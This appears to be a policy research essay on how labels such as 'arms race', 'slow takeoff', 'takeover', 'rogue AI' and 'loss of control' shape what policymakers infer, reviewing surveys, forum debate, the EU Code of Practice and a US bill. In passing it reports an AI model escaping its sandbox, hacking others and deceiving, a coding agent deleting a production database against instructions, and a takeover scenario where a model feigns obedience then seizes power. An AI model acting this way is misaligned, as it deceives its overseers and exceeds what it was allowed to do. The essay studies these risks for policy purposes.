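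Everyone in the experiment read the words "arms race", so the experiment cannot measure the phrase's effect. The results do show that people can accept the label without settling on one remedy. On average, participants weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). GovAI concludes that communicators need to explain the trade-off between the two policies. No later experiment seems to have compared responses to "arms race" with responses to another description of the same rivalry.

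Polling suggests that concern about China does not necessarily turn voters against regulation. In an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. The poll gave every respondent the same trade-off, so it did not test whether different labels change opinion.

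Critics of the label worry more about governments than voters. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a collection of essays from Cambridge that calls the label self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the essays and used to run policy at the AI company DeepMind, thinks leaders who believe in a race will act as if they are in one. She describes their only rule as "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to China, which may not be racing now but might feel compelled to if the story takes hold, and each side's belief in a race would then give the other a reason to race.

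The obvious objection is that the rivalry would exist whatever it was called. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that countries are investing because AI could greatly increase their power. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

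Harding accepts that countries will inevitably compete over AI, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The question is how much calling this rivalry a race adds to it. Answering that would take evidence that a government spent more or regulated less because its leaders thought in terms of a race. A survey experiment on the public cannot provide this, and the word's influence would be hard to separate from the influence of the other country's weapons.

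The word "arms" may also matter more than critics of the label think. "Race" suggests running faster to win, which is roughly what Cruz recommended. An arms race can also end in a treaty, and Dodge and Hochberg set out to oppose arms control as a remedy. Harding prefers a comparison with the Space Race because she thinks diplomacy turned that rivalry into a system of rules. Dropping "arms" and keeping "race" might therefore weaken the case for international limits on AI. This is a guess based on the meanings of the words, and it would be easy to test.

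### Two opposite pieces of campaign advice

Two American organisations have tested messages about AI and reached nearly opposite conclusions about fear of a takeover: one recommends a definition that calms the fear, and the other recommends evidence that makes it believable.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". FrameWorks, a think tank that helps non-profits with their communications, focused mainly on bias in AI in this project. It found that many people saw AI as an independent force opposed to humans, which made it hard for them to notice the people who design and use it. Focus group participants who had expected AI to "take over" seemed reassured after reading that it finds patterns in data and is not conscious, and they began to talk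 about it as something humans could control.

The claim about control rests mainly on focus groups and interviews, which included few of the 8,255 people in the research. The FrameWorks Institute methods supplement lists three survey experiments with 7,867 participants between July 2022 and March 2023, a pilot survey of 250, focus groups with 36 people in August 2023, and two rounds of 50 interviews, the last in August 2024.

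The pilot compared five versions of the same basic definition, so it could not show whether a different kind of definition would work better. People understood AI better after reading one, though only 21 percent thought their understanding had changed. The first survey experiment tested two of the definitions against no message, but none of the published graphs of effects shows the result for a definition alone. The graphs show that longer texts about human involvement reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4 percent in one version and 6 percent in another.

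FrameWorks also asked whether people thought the government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI. These are good questions about feasibility, but only for bias. Someone could be confident that the government can audit a hiring program and still have no idea how it would stop a hostile machine.

The other organisation, the research firm Engagious, held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. Participants used a dial to show their reactions while they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as evidence of catastrophic risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

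For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a restricted test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded speculative in the first round now seemed plausible.

The account may have caused the change, but the two rounds differed in other ways. Engagious also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people "dumber" with a more popular one that it is "dehumanizing", and added an acknowledgement to the script that the risk sounds like science fiction. It did not publish the number of participants. The result is a good reason to run a proper experiment in which one version of a text includes the incident and the other includes the executives' warnings.

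Engagious also found that participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently, so people who supported a measure were not always confident that it would work.

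This finding makes the label less important for some purposes. A legislator who wants AI companies to report incidents may not need to persuade colleagues that a takeover is likely, or even mention it. The finding also fits what some conservative men in the same groups said about the race with China. They feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

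### Whether AI is still "data processing"

The FrameWorks definition describes part of how developers build AI, since training involves finding patterns in large amounts of data. It is out of date as a description of what AI does, because some systems, called AI *agents*, now carry out tasks in several steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. FrameWorks finished its surveys in March 2023, when most people knew AI as something that recommended a film or answered a question.

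FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical details and is only a starting point. But the definition also leaves out the most important fact about agents for a policymaker, which is that they act. People who have learned that AI identifies patterns in data would struggle to explain how a model escaped from a sandbox and hacked someone.

One of the recommended sample messages says that people have to interpret what AI produces and apply it themselves. This is wrong for agents, which can apply their own output, for example by sending an email or changing a company's software. Some of the survey's "misconceptions" have also become harder to score. Disagreeing with "AI does not need human input" was clearly correct for a film recommender, but an agent may need only an instruction at the start.

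The advice to stress that AI is not conscious creates a different problem. Stressing this reassured people about a takeover, but the usual takeover argument does not depend on consciousness. It requires a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and is capable enough to resist correction. The definition therefore encourages people to mistakenly infer from AI's lack of consciousness that it cannot take over.

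Campaigners could keep the useful part of the advice without this mistake. Even with agents, people choose what to train, which accounts an agent can use, and whether to deploy it, and officials can regulate those choices. A definition could explain that AI systems learn from large amounts of data, that some can act with little supervision, and that people decide what access to give them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this definition would make AI risk seem as controllable as the FrameWorks definition apparently did.

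### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment seems to compare the labels "takeover", "loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment", with or without descriptions. The closest study is an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, reported by Travis M. in *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 to 4. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", which is close to gradual disempowerment, ranked seventh, while "Superintelligence", which is closer to takeover, ranked thirteenth.

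The wording might explain that difference, because the short definition of superintelligence began with "The hypothetical scenario", while the definition of ceding control described a process without calling it hypothetical. Superintelligence could also be dangerous without a takeover, for example if one person controlled it. Many problems with neighbouring ranks had similar scores, so small differences in rank mean little.

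The study also included an experiment in which half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer text, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, so it does not establish Travis M.'s conclusion that detail makes no difference. Everyone read at least a definition, so the result does not show how people would react to a name alone.

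*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read about officials handing over work on welfare, taxes or bail to AI. Some versions mentioned only the benefits, while others added that the government could become dependent on AI or that people might not be able to contest its decisions. The experiment measured people's sense of control and their willingness to hand over such tasks. This makes it a useful model for testing a description of gradual disempowerment, although it did not vary the name of the risk.

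The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Because the texts had different authors, arguments and examples, differences in the experts' answers could not show the effect of any particular label.

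None of these studies shows whether a different pathway label would change a policymaker's choice between, say, emergency shutdown powers and a tax on AI profits. Battiston and colleagues come closest to measuring such a choice, but the statements they used were about the economy and already promised a type of policy. There is even less evidence on feasibility. Hou and colleagues asked about safety testing and FrameWorks asked about reducing bias, but neither asked whether anyone could prevent a takeover or stop a gradual loss of influence.

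The missing experiment could use an existing method. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes a test that randomly assigned people one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which technologies the term applied to. Researchers could randomly assign people one of the three pathway names instead, then ask which remedies they would choose and whether they expect those remedies to work.

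## How to check what a label implies, with "slow takeoff" as the example

An experiment on pathway labels would take months, which is too long for someone who has to title a briefing this week. A simpler check requires only text by the label's proponents and ten to twenty people who have never worked on AI risk. This check can reveal the false inferences people are likely to draw from a label, but it can't measure how much the label changes anyone's choice of policy.

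The check works for any pathway label, including "takeover" and "gradual disempowerment", but "slow takeoff" is a good one to practise on. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers have long disagreed about whether it will be slow or fast. Under the most exact definition, even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history.

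### Three steps

The first step is to write down six properties of the pathway, using the proponents' own text and before talking to anyone:

- How fast does it start?
- What warning will people get?
- Can people reverse it?
- Who or what causes it?
- Who can act?
- When does action stop working?

Each property affects a policy decision. Speed, warning and the point at which action stops working affect how soon a government has to start acting. The cause and the people who can act affect which department takes charge, and reversibility affects how much to spend on prevention instead of repair. If the text does not cover a property, the right entry is "not stated".

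The second step is to ask outsiders what they would infer from the label alone, with no description. They should first explain in their own words what they think it means, then answer the six questions. They should be allowed to answer "don't know", because a direct question about reversibility can lead people to invent an opinion on the spot. Specialists should not try to guess outsiders' answers. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a robust finding that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and that the error grows as their backgrounds differ more.

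A small number of interviews is enough to find the common misreadings. In the study of eight terms from United Nations climate reports, researchers interviewed 20 Americans. The first ten interviews turned up 88 percent of the misunderstandings, and no new ones appeared after the seventeenth (USC Public Exchange, 2021). Finding rarer misreadings takes more interviews. If one person in ten has a particular misreading, ten interviews have a 65 percent chance of including at least one such person, and twenty have an 88 percent chance. Interviews on this scale cannot show how common a misreading is.

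The climate interviews also show why it is better to ask people to explain a term than to ask whether they understand it. Participants rated none of the eight terms as very hard, but Grist reported that more than half did not know what "mitigation" means in climate policy and associated it with law or insurance. About a third seemed to confuse it with "mediation".

The last step is to compare the two sets of answers, list the beliefs that the proponents' text contradicts, and mark those whose correction would lead an official to do something different. For example, correcting an outsider's belief that takeoff cannot begin for another fifty years might change when a minister starts work, but correcting the belief that it must involve humanoid robots would not, even though that belief is probably wrong.

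### What Christiano meant by "slow"

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* sets out the most exact definition of slow takeoff, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

The definition is easier to understand as annual growth. If output doubles in four years at a steady rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2, and *g* is about 0.19, or 19 percent a year. An economy that produced 100 units would produce 119 after one year, then 141, 168 and 200. Doubling in one year requires 100 percent growth. At an ordinary growth rate of 3 percent, the world economy takes about 23 years to double.

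The one-year doubling could come immediately after the four-year doubling, so output could quadruple in five years and the takeoff would still count as slow. Growth during the first four years need not be steady. Annual rates of 5, 5, 10 and 65 percent also double output, and the first two of those years would look like an ordinary boom in the statistics.

"Slow" therefore describes how abruptly growth accelerates, not how fast it becomes. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings that would fail Christiano's test, after scaling the test to the slower growth of the time. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was slow. AI Impacts found only two apparent cases that failed, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The data for the earlier case are very sparse.

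Christiano's "slow" view also predicts larger effects sooner. He argues that a weaker version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and almost as useful. Companies would use it, the profits would attract investment, and the AI would help with AI research. On the fast view, weaker systems make little difference until AI crosses some threshold, so the world looks fairly normal until shortly before then. On the slow view, AI is doing more at any date before the threshold, and the extra money and research bring the threshold closer. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) draws the two views as curves, and the "slow" curve is higher at every point.

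This comparison assumes that both sides agree on how hard powerful AI is to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of fast takeoff, objected in 2021 that they usually disagree. People who expect a slow takeoff tend to think powerful AI is further away, so they often expect large effects at a later date. The objection is fair about what people believe, but it does not make "slow" a better name, because a listener still cannot tell whether the speaker expects a long wait.

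### Length, smoothness and start date

"Slow takeoff" can refer to when takeoff begins (its *start date*), how long it lasts (its *length*), or whether AI improves steadily or in jumps (its *smoothness*). A takeoff could start in 2060 and last a month, or start next year and last twenty years. A smooth takeoff can also be short. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

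Alexander discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who thought "slow takeoff" was a misnomer and gave a length in years instead. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. After that, he thought AI would take between one and twelve months to become far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. This takeoff would be smooth but short. Davidson's guess about when it would start is separate, and part of it now looks wrong. He expected investment in AI to surge around 2034, and in 2023 Alexander already thought that was far too late. That error doesn't make his estimate of the takeoff's length wrong.

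*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is unusual in covering all three. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) The paper argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, and more likely if AGI comes soon. It notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff" and probably means a continuous one. If people who write about takeoff have to guess what Altman means, so will legislators who listen to him.

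Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what people measure. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until AI is close to transforming it. Output would then grow quickly despite the gradual technical progress, and Christiano's test might classify this as a fast takeoff. A finance ministry watching growth figures would get very little early warning.

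### The check on "slow takeoff"

Nobody seems to have interviewed outsiders about "slow takeoff", so the right-hand column below contains guesses that could be tested in interviews. The middle column follows Christiano's definition and his argument for it.

| Property | Christiano's account | What an outsider might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | Growth of about 19 percent a year, possibly 100 percent soon after | Small changes over decades |
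| Warning | Weaker AI transforms the economy before the most powerful AI exists | A long gap between the first signs and any serious effects |
| Reversibility | Not stated | People can stop or turn back at any stage |
| Cause | Useful AI attracts money and speeds up AI research | Don't know |
| Who can act | Not stated | Governments, through ordinary laws |
| When action stops working | Not stated | Not for a long time |

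Three of the six rows are marked "not stated", and an outsider's answers there are unsupported rather than false. An official may still plan around those answers, so a briefing that uses the term has to fill the gaps from another source.

The belief that a slow takeoff means small changes is false, and it would change decisions. A minister who expects growth to rise by a fraction of a percentage point has no reason to prepare for mass unemployment or a sudden surge in tax revenue from AI companies. The belief that there will be a long gap before serious effects is also false and would also change decisions. Suppose a law takes three years to draft and pass, and two more to come into force. If work on it starts at the beginning of a four-year doubling of the economy, the law will take effect a year after the economy has doubled.

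Another likely mistake is to treat a slow takeoff as no takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will barely speed up science or the economy. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has called takeoff "relatively slow" and expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. At that rate, an economy that was growing by 2 percent a year would grow by 2.5 percent and double in 28 years. A minister could hear two experts predict a "slow takeoff" and not realise that one expects the economy to double in 28 years and the other in four.

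Officials use this vocabulary. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that in August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". ("Doomers" are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.) In the post, reproduced in *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he argued that those narratives depended on a "rapid take-off" in which one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He said that the leading models instead had similar scores and their developers kept overtaking one another.

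That was reasonable evidence that no company had yet pulled far ahead of the others, though Sacks added that this could change. But it was no evidence against the dangers of a slow takeoff, in which one would expect several companies to compete closely. Gradual disempowerment could also happen without a rapid takeoff. The word "rapid" may not have influenced Sacks's view, so the post shows only that a senior official reasoned from the speed of takeoff to the size of the risk.

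### The dispute over the name

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, Raymond Arnold (2024) argues for dropping the term because "slow" does not normally mean "smooth". He had long assumed that a slow takeoff would take longer to arrive. He thinks a smooth takeoff would, if anything, come sooner on average, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If policymakers learn the words "slow" and "fast" as they start to pay attention to AI, he writes, "it is predictably going to cause them confusion", and many may adopt strategies that confuse how smooth a takeoff is with when it starts.

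Arnold was so sure of this that he offered to bet on it. One reader was willing to bet against him, depending on the terms, and would certainly have bet that no American president would say "slow takeoff" in a speech about the future of AI. Another thought the bad name affected only people who argue on LessWrong. These replies raise a difficulty for Arnold, because a label cannot mislead policymakers who never hear it.

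Arnold argued that the term "slow takeoff" would harm policy, but he did not measure any harm, and nobody else seems to have done so. The direct evidence is his own misreading and a comment from another reader, who had taken the term as a reason for optimism because there would be time to fix problems. Both regularly read a specialist forum, which makes their confusion more striking, but they are not policymakers. In the climate experiment on approaching disasters, replacing "rapidly" with "gradually" made the problem seem only slightly less urgent, although participants read a whole article rather than a label alone.

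Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, or "soft" and "hard". He would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but thought people would not keep using such long words. Several readers agreed that "slow" was a bad term but objected to the new ones.

One reader objected that "smooth" leaves out how long the takeoff lasts, which may matter more. A takeoff driven entirely by ever-larger computers could be perfectly smooth yet last only a year. Another reader thought that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" still suggest that ordinary people will be able to keep track of events and stay in control. "Smooth" may also lead people to confuse takeoff with the steady rise in AI test scores, which does not show when AI will begin to transform the economy.

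The LessWrong reference entry *AI Takeoff* already treats "soft" as another word for "slow" and defines a soft takeoff as one in which AI improves itself over years or decades, so anyone who looks up "soft takeoff" will find the inference that Arnold wanted to prevent. "Hard takeoff" also traditionally refers to a single AI system that outgrows everyone's ability to control it. The term therefore combines the speed of takeoff with whether power ends up with one project or many, which some readers considered the more important difference.

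Other readers defended "slow" and "fast". One compared takeoff to a journey from Los Angeles to New York. Someone who flies on Friday travels faster than someone who sets off by car on Monday, even if the driver arrives first. This use of "fast" is correct, but the same reader accepted that it would confuse people discussing how soon AI will arrive, which is the discussion policymakers are most likely to have.

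The most useful suggestion was to replace the adjective with a unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff", and state where the period starts and ends. One reader said that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, and others if it lasts more than six months. "About three years from AI that can do a fifth of jobs to AI that can do all of them" is too long for a title, but it would fit in the first sentence of a briefing, and the six-property check should produce far fewer false inferences from it. It doesn't give the start date, which needs its own sentence.

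### How the check can fail

Proponents may disagree with one another, so there may be no single account to compare with the outsiders' answers. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) lists about a dozen meanings. The economist Robin Hanson often counts as a proponent of slow takeoff because he doubts that one project will get far ahead of the others. But he also argues that AI could make the economy double every few months, which is faster than the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition. The solution is to fill in the six properties separately for each main proponent. Where the proponents' answers differ, the speaker needs to say which version they mean, and the outsider has not made a mistake.

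The meaning of a label can also change. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react. Davidson's forecast of one to twelve months from human-level AI to superintelligence is "moderate" on that scale, though Alexander had used "slow" for forecasts of this kind. Cotra now prefers to measure takeoff by how fast physical technology, such as batteries and robotics, advances once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists involved. Even on the slow view, she writes, the world would become unrecognisable within years. An official who learned the term from Bostrom and expects decades has read him correctly, but will be misled when someone else uses it to mean a few years. Anyone checking a label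 therefore has to use the text that the speaker relies on, and should check again when usage changes.

Finally, the outsiders may differ from the people who will read the label. The 20 Americans in the climate interviews came from a national sample and held varied views on climate change, but only five had no college degree. Such a sample may suit a public campaign better than a briefing for a finance committee, whose staff might connect "takeoff" with economic development, a field where the word has its own history. Interviewing a few aides who work on other subjects would be better for that briefing. For an international meeting, each translation needs separate interviews. *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) reports interviews in which 24 Germans interpreted the German versions of the climate terms.

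## What "takeover" and "loss of control" tell a policymaker

"Slow takeoff" is mostly a specialist term. Ministers and legislators are more likely to hear "takeover", "rogue AI" or "loss of control", and "loss of control" already appears in European rules and an American bill. The six-property check works for all three labels, though any account of what newcomers infer from them is again a guess.

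### Takeover

The main arguments for expecting a takeover are mostly about how AI systems would get into a position to seize power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Cotra argued in 2022 that the simplest way to develop advanced AI would probably produce a system that learns to look obedient during training. People would then trust and deploy it, and it would later seize power to control its own rewards permanently.

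Dung (2025) argues in four steps that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. People will be able to build AI systems capable of this, and they will do so because the actors involved cannot coordinate to hold back. The systems will be misaligned because alignment is so difficult, and they will seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

Neither summary gives a duration for the seizure itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses "overt and quick" to describe the kind of takeover that other researchers contrast with a slow build-up of threats.

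| Property | The takeover arguments | What a newcomer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | A quick seizure after a period of apparent obedience | A sudden attack |
| Warning | Possibly none, because the system hides its aims | Machines become visibly hostile first |
| Reversibility | Permanent | People might fight back and win, as after a failed coup |
| Cause | Misaligned goals, and competition that leads people to build the systems anyway | A machine that hates people or wants to rule them |
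| Who can act | Not stated directly, but developers and cooperating governments would fit | The armed forces |
| When action stops working | After people deploy a capable system that they wrongly trust | During the attack |

The most important mistake is probably to expect a warning. In Cotra's account, AI would behave well before a takeover, so a minister who waits for signs of hostility could wait until it is too late to act. The minister might also take a long record of obedient AI as proof that the danger has passed.

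"Takeover" easily brings to mind shutdown powers and emergency plans for the day of the attack. It may also suggest testing before release, if the official imagines a machine with secret intentions. Incident reporting is a less obvious response, since a takeover sounds like one enormous event rather than the last of many small ones. The word also doesn't suggest an agreement among companies and governments to stop building dangerous systems at the same time, a remedy that follows from Dung's second step. If they build these systems because none of them will stop first, such an agreement could prevent the takeover.

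Some philosophers use "takeover" more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Bales (2024) on three ways a takeover could disempower people. AI systems could rule over them, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A newcomer will probably picture only the first. The third could happen without an attack, in which case a plan written for an attack would not help.

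### Rogue AI

"Rogue AI" is used mainly in headlines and seems to have no standard definition. A rogue trader or police officer is one person who breaks the rules of an organisation that otherwise works. A newcomer may therefore infer that a rogue AI is a rare faulty machine that used to obey, and that the answer is to find it and switch it off.

That picture conflicts with the usual explanation of misalignment. If training gives a model the wrong goal, every copy has that goal, and switching off one copy leaves the others running. The label also excludes an AI system that does what a malicious person tells it to. And the label may make developers look less responsible than they are, much as a bank might blame its losses on a rogue trader to avoid questions about its supervision.

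*Congress Wants a Kill Switch for Rogue AI* (Dragu, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, describes proposed legislation that would let the federal government shut down some AI models. The "rogue AI" in the headline fits the label "loss of control", but the proposal covers models "that can cause catastrophic harm", and an obedient model can cause such harm too. A reader who saw only the headline would think the power was narrower than it is.

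"Rogue" has also appeared in coverage of a proposed ban on AI "superintelligence". In September 2026, Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported on a bill with prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who break its restrictions, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike a kill switch, which acts on a machine that already exists, a ban restricts the people who would build it. The word seems compatible with both remedies, so the sponsors' existing views probably explain more of the difference than the word does.

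### Four meanings of "loss of control"

People use "loss of control" for a wider range of events than "takeover", although it sounds more technical. Barrett and colleagues found that some researchers use it to mean a powerful AI system suddenly breaking out of its developer's laboratory, others a gradual loss of human influence, and others failures of systems already in use.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with help from more than 100 experts and advice from over 30 countries and organisations, defines loss of control strictly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The report concluded in February 2026 that systems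 at the time posed no immediate risk of this kind, but that was before the incidents of the following summer and autumn.

| Property | Bengio and colleagues | What a newcomer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | Varies between scenarios | One sudden moment |
| Warning | Uncertain, partly because models can recognise tests | An obvious malfunction |
| Reversibility | Extremely costly or impossible | The operator can often recover |
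| Cause | Misaligned AI, or a person who directs AI to undermine control | An accident or a careless operator |
| Who can act | Developers, deployers and governments, for instance by limiting what AI can access | Whoever is operating the system |
| When action stops working | Not stated, though preparation may have to start well in advance | Some time after control is lost |

The most serious false inference is that control can be regained, as it often is a second after a driver loses control of a car on ice. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), whose "playbook" on loss of control is written for policymakers, found that other industries use the phrase differently. On the roads, it can mean that a car has turned away from the driver's intended path. In cybersecurity, it can mean that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data, and in the nuclear industry, that a radioactive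 source has gone missing. An official from one of these fields may never ask what the term means for AI, because they already know a precise definition that is wrong for AI.

Stix and colleagues try to reduce the confusion by dividing loss of control into three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
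- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the others included pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure. The researchers set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American threshold for counting a cyberattack as a national event.

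The degrees are useful, but they rest on less data than the published graph suggests. The graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), but the researchers used the same economic estimate for both. Every scenario therefore scores the same on both axes, and the graph cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a smaller one that nobody can stop. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, well above the $1.4 billion limit for a deviation, so that category is based only on the threshold and not on any scenario. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are not exact.

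They also criticised the 2025 edition of the Safety Report for requiring "no clear path to regaining control", because it was unclear whether this included cases where recovery was possible but extremely difficult. The 2026 edition includes cases where recovery is "extremely costly", so its definition covers at least the worst cases of bounded loss of control. But the report gives no figure for "extremely costly", and a finance minister and a software company would probably choose different ones.

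Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if people use AI to produce more fake evidence than courts can process, the courts can no longer do their job, even though no AI system has escaped or disobeyed anyone.

This definition draws attention to making courts, power grids and governments harder to disrupt, a remedy that the other definitions can leave out. But it is too broad for a law. A city that cannot clear its streets after a snowstorm has also failed to achieve a goal, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible. A duty to report every such case would produce too many reports to read.

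### A case that counts and does not count

Stix and colleagues mention a coding AI that deleted a company's production database after people had told it to change nothing. They think this could count as loss of control under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or switch off a model, and nobody could reliably direct this one. But people regained control easily, so the case does not meet the Safety Report's 2025 or 2026 definition.

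The table applies each definition to the database and to the flooded courts, assuming that the AI in the second case did what its users asked.

| Definition | Deleted database | Courts flooded with fake evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Only as a deviation | No |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

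Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about the database incident and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control. A broad definition helps a government notice small failures that may come before large ones. But Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf", because people who keep hearing the term applied to minor failures may stop taking it seriously.

The EU Code only arguably covers the deleted database. The relevant sentence covers it when read alone, but in cases of doubt, companies should interpret the Code's list of risks in light of the severity of the harm and the EU AI Act's definition of *systemic risk*. That definition requires a significant impact on the European market, which one deleted database probably does not have.

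### What the European Code requires

Loss of control is one of four risks that companies following the Code must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company must describe how each risk could arise, test its model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if not. It must also send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

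The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, but a company that does not follow it must comply with the AI Act in some other way. The people who led the drafting expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

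Because loss of control is one of the four listed risks, companies cannot skip it. They also have to look for other systemic risks, but they can decide that a risk outside the list does not apply to them. The definition of loss of control affects which scenarios they examine, and it is broad enough to leave them a good deal of choice. One company might test whether its model ignores instructions, and another whether it resists being shut down.

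Incident reporting works differently. The Code sets deadlines according to the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own *weights* (the numbers that make up the model) out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

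Loss of control is not on this list, so if a model resisted shutdown for an hour and harmed nobody, none of the deadlines would seem to apply. If an AI deleted a database and the company judged this to be serious harm to property, the company would have fifteen days to report it, whether or not anyone called it a loss of control. An official who hears that the Code covers loss of control might wrongly assume that companies must report every case.

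### What the American bill would require

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the U.S. Congress had not enacted as of February 2026. The bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They range from alarming behaviour, such as subverting shutdown mechanisms, to routine behaviour, such as acting contrary to instructions or deviating from rules set by an operator. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 210 words when its operator has set a limit of 200.

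The bill would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would measure how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control, and would recommend containment measures and contingency plans.

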